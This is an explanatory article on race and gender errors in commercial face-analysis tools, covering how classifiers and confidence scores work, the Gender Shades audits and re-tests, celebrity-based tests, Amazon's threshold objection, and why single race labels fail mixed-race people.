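# Race and gender errors in commercial face-analysis tools, and why a single race label fails for mixed-race people

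## What face-analysis tools do and what their labels mean

Face-analysis tools take a photograph of a face and return guesses about the person in it, such as an age range, a gender or, in some products, a race. Many run as online services that other companies build into their own software. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) describes how marketers use them to aim advertisements at particular groups and how stores use them to track shoppers. Age estimation also plays a part in the age checks that recent laws call for, according to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The tools make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. For someone of mixed ancestry, it may also be unclear which single race label would count as correct. To judge these errors, readers need to know how a tool arrives at a label and what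 the label describes.

### Detection, analysis and recognition

Face detection determines whether a picture contains a face, and where, as when a camera app draws a box around every face in view. Google's *Face Detection*, a public description of one detector, lists boxes, facial landmark positions and head tilt among the detector's outputs, and says that these do not include identity or demographics. Face analysis predicts attributes of the person, as when a screen in a shop estimates that the customer in front of it is a woman in her thirties. Face recognition determines whose face is in a picture by comparing it with other pictures. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares the face with one stored face, while a police search compares it with a whole database.

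People often use these terms loosely. Some firms market face-analysis products as facial recognition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), and in 2021 the US Government Accountability Office defined facial recognition technology to cover all three tasks. In 2019 ITIF, a technology think tank, complained in its *Note to Press* that newspapers had presented errors in gender classification (labeling a face "male" or "female") as errors in face recognition. The complaint has some merit because the two kinds of error do different harm. A recognition error can lead the police to the wrong person, whereas a gender classifier can misdescribe many people but cannot identify anyone.

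It is less clear how much the technology behind classification and recognition differs. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) states that classification analyses one image while recognition compares two, and calls the technology "entirely different". Yet both tasks begin by detecting a face and extracting features from it, and Scheuerman and colleagues note that the same software may do both. The programming tutorial *Race and Ethnicity Prediction in Keras* shows how similar the two can be by turning VGG-Face, a recognition network, into a race classifier. It replaces the network's 2,622 outputs, one for each person in the training data, with six race categories and leaves all but the last seven layers unchanged.

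### One request, step by step

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out a face-analysis tool called Rekognition. A developer sends it a JPEG or PNG file and lists the attributes they want. According to AWS's *DetectFaces* reference page, the service detects up to 100 faces, starting with the largest. For each face, it returns a bounding box and attributes such as an age range, a gender, and whether the person has a beard or wears glasses. Race is not one of the attributes. Clarifai, a smaller company, did offer race classification. According to its *New Demographics Workflow for Age, Race and Gender Classification* (2020), the tool can return only seven race labels: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino Hispanic and "Southern Eastern", which presumably means Southeast Asian.

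Clarifai sums up the steps from picture to answer as detect, crop, classify. Once the detector has found a face, the program crops it and scales it to a fixed size. Clarifai's *Appearance Gender Classifer* uses crops of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so its network takes in about 150,000 numbers. Clarifai warns that faces smaller than about 50 by 50 pixels may give poor results. The network is a ResNet34, a standard design with 34 layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of earlier ones. Just before the final layer, 512 numbers remain, which together summarise the face. These numbers have no names, and none of them simply stands for nose width or hair length.

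The final layer turns the list into one raw score per category. It multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, using a different set of weights for each category. A function with the name softmax then converts the raw scores into outputs between zero and one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here z₁ to zₙ are the raw scores for the n categories, exp is the exponential function, and pᵢ is the output for category i. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing each term by the total makes the outputs sum to one.

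If the raw scores for three categories are 3, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the outputs are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, which sum to 1 before rounding. If the second raw score rises from 1 to 3, the first category's output drops from 0.84 to 0.49, although its own raw score has not changed. Because the total is fixed, no face can score 0.9 on two categories. Only the differences between raw scores affect the outputs, so −7, −9 and −10 give the same outputs as 3, 1 and 0. A photograph that fits every category badly can therefore still get a high score for one of them, because softmax has no output for "none of these".

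A sample response from Kairos, another vendor, scores one face at 0.98536 for "hispanic", 0.00716 for "black", 0.00714 for "white", 0.00031 for "asian" and 0.00003 for "other". The five scores add up to one. The category with the highest score becomes the label, and that score, or a number the vendor derives from it, becomes the confidence score.

Confidence scores are easy to misread, partly because a response may contain several. AWS's *FaceDetail* has one score for the confidence that a box holds a face, "and not a different object such as a tree", and a separate score for each attribute. In a sample response from AWS, the first is 100 and the score for "Male" is 99.57. A high score also doesn't guarantee a correct label. In 2019 ITIF quoted Amazon's advice to set a threshold of 99% or more wherever a misclassification could harm the person in the picture. A threshold helps only to the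 extent that wrong labels get lower scores than right ones.

Softmax scores for race describe how a picture compares with the training faces that carried each label. They don't measure the shares of a person's ancestry, so someone with four Hispanic grandparents could easily get 0.3 for "Hispanic". Yet Kairos told members of the public who uploaded selfies that it could reveal their "ethnic makeup as expressed by percentages", for example 50% African American, 20% Asian and 30% Hispanic. On the same page, the company conceded that this was nothing like a DNA test and was based only on physical appearance.

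### Training on faces that people have labelled

The network's weights come from training. Developers typically start with a large set of face images that people have labelled for particular characteristics, as Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker explain in *How Computers See Gender* (2019). For each face, the training program computes a penalty from the network's outputs. A common choice is −log p, where p is the output for the category the labeller chose. The penalty is zero if p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole set many times.

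Nobody consults the people in the pictures during this procedure. If labellers marked 70 out of 100 similar-looking faces "female" and the other 30 "male", the network gets the lowest average penalty by outputting 0.7 for "female" on all of them. At best, then, a confidence score estimates how often the labellers would have applied a label to such a face, and trained networks are often more confident than that. If the labellers tended to mistake women with short hair for men, a network that makes the same mistake gets a lower penalty than one that labels these women correctly.

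The labellers' habits show first in the choice of categories. Scheuerman and colleagues examined the documentation of 92 image databases used in face research. The Radboud Faces Database had two racial categories, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". PubFig had "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian", and for gender it had "male" and "attractive woman", but no plain "female" or "attractive man". Of the 92 databases, 33 had gender labels for individual images, and 15 of those also had race labels. The documentation explained how people had assigned the gender labels for only 4 of the 33, and the race labels for only 6 of the 15. For most of these databases, outsiders therefore cannot find out whose judgements a network trained on them would reproduce.

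A network's reliability also depends on which faces are in its training set. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) found that existing public datasets were "strongly biased toward Caucasian faces", which can make a network less reliable on everyone else, so they built a dataset with a more even racial mix. A balanced set gives the network more examples from neglected groups, but people still have to decide which group each face belongs to.

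### What "race" and "gender" may stand for

Alex Moreira, an invented person, lives in Boston and has a mother from Cape Verde and a father from Portugal. Alex ticks "Black" on forms. This is Alex's self-identified race, the race or races a person says they belong to. Dataset annotators who see only a cropped photograph choose "Latino Hispanic". This is Alex's ascribed race, the race other people assign to a person by looking. A DNA test estimates that Alex's genetic ancestry is 65% European and 35% West African, but no biological rule sets the proportion at which someone starts to belong to a race. A dermatologist puts Alex at type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types from the palest (I) to the darkest (VI). Some audits sort faces by skin type instead of race because skin type is easier to judge from a picture. But people of very different ancestry can share a skin type,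 and siblings can have different ones.

Face datasets mostly record ascribed race, whatever their documentation calls it. Scheuerman and colleagues found that authors used "race" and "ethnicity" interchangeably for a label based on skin tone and facial features rather than traceable ancestry.

"Gender" is no simpler. Alex identifies as non-binary, has an "F" for female in their passport, and has short hair and a square jaw that lead most strangers to say "man". So self-identified gender, recorded sex and the way others read the face give three different answers. (In their 2019 study, Scheuerman and colleagues draw a similar line between the gender people hold inwardly, the gender they perform and the one in demographic records.)

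According to AWS's *Gender*, Amazon's tool predicts gender from how a face looks in a particular image and is not meant to establish anyone's gender identity. A male actor in a long wig and earrings, for instance, might be labeled female. AWS suggests using the labels for overall statistics, such as the share of women among a website's users, and advises against using them for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services. Clarifai similarly listed its race labels under "Multicultural Appearance". Presenting the labels as descriptions of appearance is more honest than calling them simply "race" or "gender", but a customer who receives the word "female" in a data field may never see the caveat.

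### Reference labels and error rates

Suppose a tool returns "Latino Hispanic" and "male" for Alex. The race label matches the annotators' answer but not Alex's own. The gender label matches what strangers say but not the passport, and it can't match Alex's own answer because the tool has no category for it. Whether these labels count as errors depends on the reference label, which is the label that auditors treat as correct and compare with the tool's answer.

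Auditors often take reference labels from annotators, though they can also take them from documents or from the people pictured. When Google checked whether its face detector missed some groups more than others, paid annotators labelled the skin tone, age and gender presentation of each face. The model card (a developer's public description of a model) for *age gender race prediction* reports 81% accuracy for race on 2,000 advertising images, each labelled by three annotators. Half of the images were AI-generated. The faces in those 1,000 images aren't of real people, so they have no self-identified race or ancestry for a label to match. For them, accuracy can only mean agreement with the annotators, who may also disagree with one another.

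A single accuracy figure can mislead even when everyone accepts the reference labels. Auditors therefore compute a subgroup error rate, which is the share of faces in one group that a tool labels wrongly.

- Group A has 950 faces, and the tool gets 19 wrong: an error rate of 2%.
- Group B has 50 faces, and the tool gets 20 wrong: an error rate of 40%.

The tool is right 96.1% of the time overall, but it is wrong for two in five members of group B. Real products have shown gaps of similar size. Gendered Innovations' *Facial Recognition* summarises 2018 tests in which commercial gender classifiers got 35% of darker-skinned women wrong and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. If a tool gets 40% of 50 faces wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%, so a useful audit needs enough faces in every group it reports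 on.

An audit also needs a second reference label to sort the faces into groups. If a tool gets Alex's gender wrong, an audit that sorts by self-identified race counts the error in the Black subgroup, while one that relies on annotators counts it in the Latino subgroup.

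## Public figures labelled wrongly, and what such cases show

Much of the difficulty with an invented person such as Alex Moreira is deciding which label would be correct. This is easier with famous people, at least for gender and age. Serena Williams's date of birth is public, and readers don't need annotators to know that "male" is the wrong label for her picture. Still, tests on famous faces have produced results that seem contradictory. In 2018 the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini published a series of failures on pictures of celebrated Black women. *Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools for Inferring Gender* (Jung, An and colleagues, 2018) found that commercial tools got the gender of 95% to 100% of celebrities right. Both findings can be true because the two projects chose their pictures in very different ways.

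### "AI, Ain't I a Woman?"

Buolamwini posted her video *AI, Ain't I A Woman?* on 28 June 2018. It sets a spoken-word poem to screen recordings of commercial tools processing pictures of six women: Sojourner Truth, Ida B. Wells, Shirley Chisholm, Michelle Obama, Serena Williams and Oprah Winfrey. The title comes from a speech that Truth, who had escaped slavery, gave to a women's rights convention in 1851.

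In her book *Unmasking AI* (2023), excerpted in Literary Hub, Buolamwini describes how she made the video. She searched online for popular pictures of each woman, and her research intern, Deborah Raji, ran them through tools from companies including IBM, Amazon and Microsoft. Buolamwini also recorded her screen while uploading pictures to the companies' public demo pages. Christie Dougherty's law-review article *AI, Ain't I a Woman* adds Google and the face-analysis service Face++ to the list of tools.

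| Person and picture | Tool | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sojourner Truth, historical portrait | Google | "gentleman" |
| Serena Williams | not named | "male" |
| Michelle Obama, school-aged | not named | "toupee" |
| Michelle Obama, picture shown to Congress | Microsoft Azure Computer Vision | "young man", in a caption |
| Oprah Winfrey, when young | not named | no face detected |
| Oprah Winfrey, professional photograph | Amazon Rekognition, earlier version | 76.5% likely to be a man |
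| Ida B. Wells | not named | man |
| Shirley Chisholm | not named | wrong gender, exact label not given |

The cases of Truth, Williams, the school-aged Obama and the young Winfrey come from the book extract, which names the tool only for Truth. The extract also quotes the label "clean shaven adult man" without linking it to a particular woman. The Microsoft caption appears in Buolamwini's written testimony to a US House committee, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* (2019). The score for Winfrey comes from *Amazon*, a 2019 BBC News report with a screenshot from the video.

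Less is documented about the errors involving Wells and Chisholm. According to Popular Science's *How this programmer and poet thinks we should tackle racially biased AI*, the video shows IBM's Watson and other tools misidentifying Wells, Winfrey and Obama as men, but the article does not specify which tool got which picture wrong. The Stanford Daily's *HAI 2019 Fall Conference* (2019) lists Chisholm, along with Wells and Obama, among the women whose gender the software got wrong.

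These failures come from several functions, only some of which classify gender in the strict sense. Jung and colleagues left Google's image service out of their test because it did not offer gender as an attribute. "Gentleman" therefore probably came from a general image labeller, which names whatever a picture seems to contain. "Toupee" looks like the same kind of output. The poem's speaker mentions it together with "a wig" and "a bouffant" and asks whether there are no words for braids and locks. A labeller can return only the words in its vocabulary, so a hairstyle the developers left out will get either no label or a wrong one.

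Microsoft's "young man" was part of an automatic caption, and Buolamwini points out that the tool had detected Obama's face correctly. With the young Winfrey, the tool failed at an earlier step because it found no face to classify. An audit that counts only wrong gender labels would miss this case.

The other picture of Winfrey did produce a gender label, though with a score far below Amazon's recommended threshold of 99%.

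Buolamwini calls her recordings "counter-demos", because companies demonstrate their successes and she was "collecting examples to show the limitations". The recordings prove that products on sale in 2018 made these mistakes, but a collection like this has no denominator, so it cannot give an error rate. Dougherty's article obscures this limit by connecting the video with a test of more than 1,200 images. That test was Gender Shades, a separate audit in which Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians.

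Still, Buolamwini found a failure for every one of the six women, so errors on pictures of this kind can't have been very rare unless she and Raji tried a great many pictures. Suppose they tried ten pictures of each woman on five tools, making 50 attempts per woman (these numbers are invented). Suppose also that the errors were independent, although different tools may well get the same pictures wrong. If the tools got 1% of such pictures wrong, the chance of at least one failure for a given woman would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, and the chance of finding one for every one of the six would be only 0.4%. With an error rate of 5%, these chances rise to 92% and 62%.

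### The Black Panther Face Scorecard

Raji had already carried out a smaller test in February 2018, using the cast of the superhero film *Black Panther*. Buolamwini chose the film because four of its main characters are darker-skinned women, the group for which her research had found the highest error rates. Quartz published the write-up, which covers nine characters and five companies' online demos. Each character's scorecard had up to 18 points. An age estimate counted as correct if it was within two years of the actor's age in the photograph.

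Every gender label for the men was correct, while several tools misclassified women. Okoye, the general Danai Gurira plays with a shaved head, got the lowest score, 6 out of 18. The tools from Clarifai and Kairos did not detect her face. Age estimates were mostly wrong for everyone. IBM's tool put Angela Bassett, then in her late fifties, between 18 and 24. Race labels were almost always right, with a few errors among the women.

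The scorecard is better evidence than the video in one respect, since it counts successes as well as failures. According to the write-up, female characters scored 20% lower than male ones overall, but this figure combines detection, age and other attributes, so it does not measure the gap in gender errors. The write-up also cautions that nine faces are too few to support generalisations, and that the tools may have changed since the test.

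### One hundred celebrities on four tools

Jung and colleagues, at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, wanted to know whether social scientists could rely on such tools to infer the demographics of social media users. They took photographs and personal details of celebrities from the website FamousBirthdays.com and checked the details against other sources. They fixed in advance how many people to draw from each group, and the resulting stratified sample had 33 white, 33 Black and 34 Asian celebrities, spread about evenly over three age bands. Of the 100, 47 were women.

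They ran the pictures through Face++, IBM's Bluemix Visual Recognition, Amazon's Rekognition and Microsoft's Azure Face API. They also tested the tools on IMDb-Wiki, a collection of about 52,000 pictures of people with entries on the film site IMDb or Wikipedia. Many of these pictures are harder to analyse because, for example, they are in black and white or show several faces.

| Tool | Face found, 100 celebrities | Gender right, 100 celebrities | Face found, IMDb-Wiki | Gender right, IMDb-Wiki |
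|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 100% | 100% | 62.4% | 92% |
| IBM | 98% | 95% | 79.7% | 70% |
| Amazon | 99% | 99% | 76.8% | 95% |
| Microsoft | 99% | 100% | 71.2% | 97% |

The tools were much less accurate on age, picking the right age band for only 28% to 53% of faces even in the clean celebrity pictures. Only Face++ returned a race (white, Black or Asian), and it was right for 93 of the 100 celebrities. Jung and colleagues suggest that the high quality of the pictures may explain this result and call for tests on noisier images.

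### How both findings can hold

The most obvious difference between the tests is how the researchers chose the pictures. Buolamwini looked for failures and published those she found, while Jung and colleagues chose their sample first and reported all the results. A tool that is right 99 times out of 100 will do very well on a sample chosen in advance, but someone looking for failures will still find some to publish.

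The pictures differed too. Jung and colleagues describe their pictures as very clear, and most were presumably recent, since the researchers needed to know when each was taken. Truth died in 1883, so any photograph of her is a nineteenth-century print. Some of the video's pictures show Obama and Winfrey when they were young. Training sets may well contain few old prints or pictures of Black children. Both halves of the table cover well-known people, but between them Amazon's gender errors rose from 1% to 5% and IBM's from 5% to 30%, which gives an idea of how much picture quality can matter.

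Jung and colleagues computed gender accuracy only on the faces that the tools detected, so a missed face does not count as a gender error. This hardly matters for the celebrity pictures, because the tools missed two faces at most. On IMDb-Wiki, Face++ found a face in 62.4% of the pictures and got the gender right for 92% of those, so it returned a correct gender for only about 57% of all pictures. In such a test, the young Winfrey's picture would have lowered a tool's detection rate without affecting its gender accuracy.

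The sample made labelling race about as simple as it can be, because all 100 celebrities had a reference label that matched one of Face++'s three answers. Neither the sample nor the tool had a mixed-race category. Some of the 33 Black celebrities may well have had a white or Asian parent, but the test would have counted "Black" as the only correct answer for them. The 93% figure therefore doesn't measure how the tool treats people who belong to two of its categories.

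### What a small sample can rule out

Face++ found all 100 faces and made no gender errors, so it must have labelled all 33 Black celebrities correctly. That does not prove that its error rate for such faces was zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting one face right is 1 − p, and the chance of getting n faces right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, statisticians often set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

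(1 − p)³³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/33) ≈ 0.087

A tool that makes no errors on the 33 faces in this sample could still get up to about one in twelve Black celebrities wrong, at 95% confidence. If its true error rate were above 8.7%, it would get all 33 right in fewer than one in 20 such tests.

The upper limit on the error rate is higher for smaller groups. If the 47 women were spread evenly over the three racial groups, about 16 of them were Black, and no errors on 16 faces is compatible with an error rate of up to 17%. Four of the nine *Black Panther* characters are women, so presumably five are men, and a tool that gets all five right could still have an error rate of up to 45%. Testing five tools on the same five men doesn't produce 25 independent cases. To show with the same confidence that an error rate is below 1%, an auditor would need 299 faces without a mistake.

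IBM's 95% accuracy means about five wrong answers, and Jung and colleagues do not break down their gender results by race. If all five errors had been on Black women, their error rate would have been 5 out of 16, or 31%, though nothing in the results suggests that this extreme case occurred. Some of the five may not have been wrong labels, because IBM's tool sometimes returned "woman" with a score of zero and the researchers counted every such answer as an error.

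But sample size does not fully explain the difference between the two tests' results. A tool with the 35% error rate that Gender Shades found for darker-skinned women would have only about one chance in 1,000 of labelling all 16 Black women in the celebrity test correctly (0.65¹⁶ ≈ 0.001). So for the tools with perfect scores, the celebrity test rules out an error rate that high on clear photographs of famous Black women. Either the faces in the two tests differed in ways that affected the results, or the tools had changed between the tests. Skin type is one plausible difference, because many Black celebrities have fairly light skin.

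All these limits assume that the people tested were chosen at random from the group in question, but celebrities are not a random sample of the general public. Even a test with 299 famous women and no mistakes would be weak evidence of how a tool performs on women who have never been professionally photographed.

### Why auditors use famous faces

Public figures are useful for testing these tools partly because the facts about them are on record. With a birthday and the date of a photograph, an auditor can calculate someone's exact age in it. Jung and colleagues found ordinary people much harder to label. They picked 1,000 Twitter profile images at random and asked three paid workers to judge the gender and age band of the person in each. All three agreed on a gender for only 592 images and on an age band for only 165. The rest showed no face or several faces, or the workers disagreed. Leaving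 out the disagreements makes a test easier, because the faces that people find hard to label may also be the ones the tools get wrong.

The facts about race are less certain, even for celebrities. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025), a study of commercial tools that compare faces, took the race of 80 celebrities from Wikipedia and other public information. Such sources may repeat what celebrities have said about themselves or what journalists have assumed.

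Famous people's pictures are also easy to find, so others can repeat a test. And readers can see the mistake for themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence Has a Problem With Gender and Racial Bias* (2019), an essay for *TIME*, Buolamwini argues that if the technology fails even women as iconic as Winfrey, Obama and Williams, people should re-examine how companies build it and whom it serves. Her doctoral thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits* (Buolamwini, 2022), introduces the term "evocative audit" for work that shows what a failure means for a particular person. In her view it complements a statistical audit, which measures how common the failures are but may leave people unmoved. The video reached people whom a technical paper probably would not have. In a WHYY interview, *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation*, Buolamwini said that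 the defence ministers of all EU countries saw it before a discussion of autonomous weapons.

### What famous faces distort

Celebrities tend to appear in well-lit, styled photographs. Make-up, long hair and jewellery may help a gender classifier that has learned to rely on them, so a tool can perform better on these photographs of actresses than on everyday photographs of the same women. Buolamwini told WHYY that the women societies celebrate also tend to have lighter skin and to fit narrow ideas of how a woman should look.

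The same preference affects training, because developers have built many face datasets from pictures of celebrities. According to figures from IBM researchers in Buolamwini's testimony, darker-skinned people make up 14.2% of CelebA, 12% of IMDB-Face and 18% of PubFig, the dataset with the "attractive woman" category. A network trained on these sets gets many examples of famous women but comparatively few who look like Truth or Chisholm.

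The training set may even contain the test picture and its correct label, so a right answer could show only that the network has memorised the picture. To reduce this risk, *A Rapid Test* uses only photographs that appeared online within the 12 months before the test. Buolamwini's widely shared pictures and the celebrity photographs from FamousBirthdays.com have no such safeguard. But this problem weakens a good result more than a bad one. If a tool had been trained on a popular picture of Winfrey with the right label, returning "man" for that picture would be even more surprising.

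*A Rapid Test* tested face recognition on celebrity pictures collected in 2022, then repeated the test in 2024. Amazon's tool had improved, even on the 2022 pictures, so the researchers concluded that Amazon had probably changed the model. This isn't direct evidence about gender labels, but it shows why a screenshot from 2018 is poor evidence of what the same product does now.

Researchers can easily leave out mixed-race people when they choose whose faces to test. The 80 celebrities in *A Rapid Test* come from lists of Asian, Black and white people. For a second sample of Olympic athletes, the researchers deliberately chose countries where they believed "demographic mixing has been limited", though their list for Africa includes Trinidad and Tobago, where many people have South Asian or mixed ancestry. Clear-cut groups make error rates easier to compare, but they exclude the people for whom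 a single label is most likely to fail.

When an AI model describes a whole picture in sentences, it is harder to tell what a gender label is based on, because the model can use anything in the picture. Harvard Art Museums (2024) published a description that a model on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service had written of a portrait card of Sojourner Truth. The model called her a "person" and an "individual", so it avoided the mistake behind "gentleman" by not giving a gender. It also read her name from the caption printed on the card. If it had written "woman", nobody could have told whether the word came from her face, her dress or her name. An auditor could crop the card down to the face, but a model that recognises a famous face might still supply the gender from information about that person in its training data.

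## Women classified as men: measured errors and their causes

In 2017, the standard test sets had too few dark-skinned women to measure reliably how often gender classifiers fail on them. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the 500 people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark meant to be geographically diverse. They therefore built their own test set and ran three commercial tools on it. The worst tool labelled 35% of the darker-skinned women "male". All three companies soon released better versions, but researchers still disagree about why the tools made these errors.

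### Gender Shades

The new test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, consists of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Buolamwini and Gebru chose these countries because they have many women in parliament and most of their people have either very dark or very light skin. Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled each person's gender and Fitzpatrick skin type, and a dermatologist decided the final skin type labels. The paper calls types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker". The annotators judged gender from names, titles such as "Ms" and the photograph, so the reference label is the gender that other people perceive.

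In April and May 2017, the researchers sent the portraits to tools from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table shows the share of each group that the tools assigned the wrong gender.

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
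| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines the error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which would normally be the share of "female" labels that are wrong. But the figures add up only if the rate for women is the share of women labelled "male". Face++ got 21.3% of all women and 0.7% of all men wrong. Weighted by the 44.6% of women and 55.4% of men in the set, this gives 9.9%, close to the reported total.)

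Women classified as men accounted for 95.9% of Face++'s gender errors. IBM's and Microsoft's tools did worse on darker-skinned people of both genders, and labelled a fair number of darker-skinned men "female". IBM's tool misgendered about 38 of these men, compared with about 21 lighter-skinned women, and women made up only about three quarters of its errors.

NIST had already reported in 2015 that nine gender classifiers were 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points less accurate on women than on men. However, NIST used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at gender and skin type together and found that darker-skinned women, who were 21% of the people in the set, accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors.

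Differences in picture quality between countries don't explain most of the gap in error rates. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 portraits have consistent lighting and include people of both skin types. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, much the same as in the full set. Microsoft's tool classified the gender of every other South African correctly. The comparison is imperfect because only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women.

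The sample of 271 women is also large enough to rule out chance, since an error rate of 34.7% is compatible with a true rate between about 29% and 41%. But that range applies only to women who resemble those in the benchmark. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that middle-aged Scandinavian and African politicians do not represent, for example, white and Black Americans.

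### The re-test of August 2018

The companies received the results in December 2017, two months before publication, and all three released new versions within about seven months. On 21 August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the new versions. They also tested Amazon's and Kairos's tools, which the first audit had left out, and published the results in January 2019.

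| Tool | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | not tested | 8.7% |

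Microsoft and Face++ had nearly closed the gap in a little over a year, and IBM had halved it. Amazon and Kairos were about where the other three had been in 2017. This suggests that public criticism pushed the named companies to act, but doesn't prove it, because nobody had run Amazon's and Kairos's tools on the portraits in 2017, and those tools may have improved too.

IBM's researchers found almost the same result for the company's tool. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) collected portraits from the same six parliaments and labelled the skin types themselves. The August 2018 version of the tool misclassified 17.5% of the darker-skinned women in this set.

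A company could have tuned its tool to the faces in the re-test without improving it as much on others. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the companies the benchmark, but anyone could download very similar portraits, as IBM's researchers did in January 2018. If IBM tuned its tool this way, it had limited success.

In the celebrity test by Jung and colleagues, Amazon's tool got the gender of only about one in 100 people wrong, so the parliamentarians' faces were probably much harder for it.

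### Amazon's objection and the 99% threshold

Amazon rejected the re-test the day after the results came out. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, AWS manager Matt Wood objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of the tool and had not stated their confidence threshold. He also complained that they had judged face recognition by a test of face analysis.

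The point about the version is correct, because Amazon updated its tool in November 2018 and the results no longer described the product on sale by January 2019. But they still described what customers used in August 2018.

For the new version, Wood cited an internal test on 12,000 pictures, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. Amazon found "no significant difference in accuracy" between the groups. This is potentially strong evidence of improvement, because with 1,000 women per group, even a gap of five percentage points would have been easy to detect. But Wood's post includes neither the error rates nor the source of the pictures. Amazon also sorted people by ethnicity, so its "African American" group may have included many women with fairly light skin.

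Raji and Buolamwini counted whichever label had the higher score, however small its lead, instead of applying Amazon's recommended threshold of 99%. ITIF argued that this exaggerates the problem and pointed to IBM, which had reported an error rate of 3.46% in its own replication. The re-test had found 17% for IBM's tool on darker-skinned women. The rates differ mainly because IBM counted only labels with a score above 99%.

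However, a threshold does not correct any labels. The tool still returns "male" or "female" for each face, with a score, and the customer's software has to discard the low-scoring labels. A woman whose wrong label scores below the threshold ends up with no label instead of the right one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool labels 100 women, 70 of them correctly. A threshold then removes 20 of the 30 wrong labels and 15 of the 70 correct ones. Of the 65 labels that remain, 10 are wrong, so the error rate has fallen from 30% to about 15%. But only 55 women now have a correct label, down from 70.

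An audit that uses a threshold should therefore report, for each group, both the error rate among the remaining labels and the share of faces left unlabeled. ITIF gives only an error rate for IBM, and Wood gives neither number for Amazon. The unlabeled share probably differs a lot between groups. Buolamwini and Gebru found that IBM's 2017 scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A 99% threshold would have removed many more labels from these women than from anyone else. A shop that counted its customers this way would count fewer of these women as men, but it would leave many of them out of the count.

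Some wrong labels also come with high scores. Muthukumar and colleagues found that in August 2018, IBM's tool gave almost every darker-skinned woman an extreme score for either male or female. A threshold of 90% would have let many of the errors through. IBM's figure of 3.46% suggests that a 99% threshold would have caught most of them, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal.

Customers might not use a confidence threshold. A US sheriff's office that used Amazon's tool said it neither set nor used one, Biometric Update reported. The office used the tool to identify people, not to classify their gender, but there is little reason to expect customers to take more care with gender labels.

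ITIF also argued that police have no real use for gender classification. That may be true, but they do have uses for other kinds of face analysis. In her 2019 testimony, Buolamwini cited a report that IBM had used New York police footage to develop a video search tool that could look for people by hair colour, skin tone and facial hair.

The 31.4% figure is a fair measure of the labels Amazon's tool returned in August 2018. It overstates the errors for a customer who followed Amazon's advice, but by an unknown amount.

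### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most of these numbers may not describe the tools available today. IBM has left the market, Microsoft has withdrawn its gender labels, and Amazon may have changed its tool in the years since it was tested. More recent tests have looked at classifiers that anyone can download.

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three of these, DeepFace, InsightFace and FairFace, on faces from two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. On neutral faces of Black women from the older version, DeepFace got the gender right only 32.5% of the time and InsightFace 39.5%, both worse than random guessing. On faces from the newer version, both were right 58.5% of the time. Both classifiers were least accurate on Black women. FairFace was right at least 95.5% of the time for women of every race. DeepFace was right for at least 98.5% of men in every condition.

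The only possible reference label for a generated face is the gender that the researchers specified in the prompt. If the generator gives Black women masculine features, the pictures themselves lower a classifier's accuracy. The jump from 32.5% to 58.5% suggests that this matters, because only the pictures had changed. Still, FairFace classified both sets accurately, so most of the pictures must have contained enough information for a correct answer.

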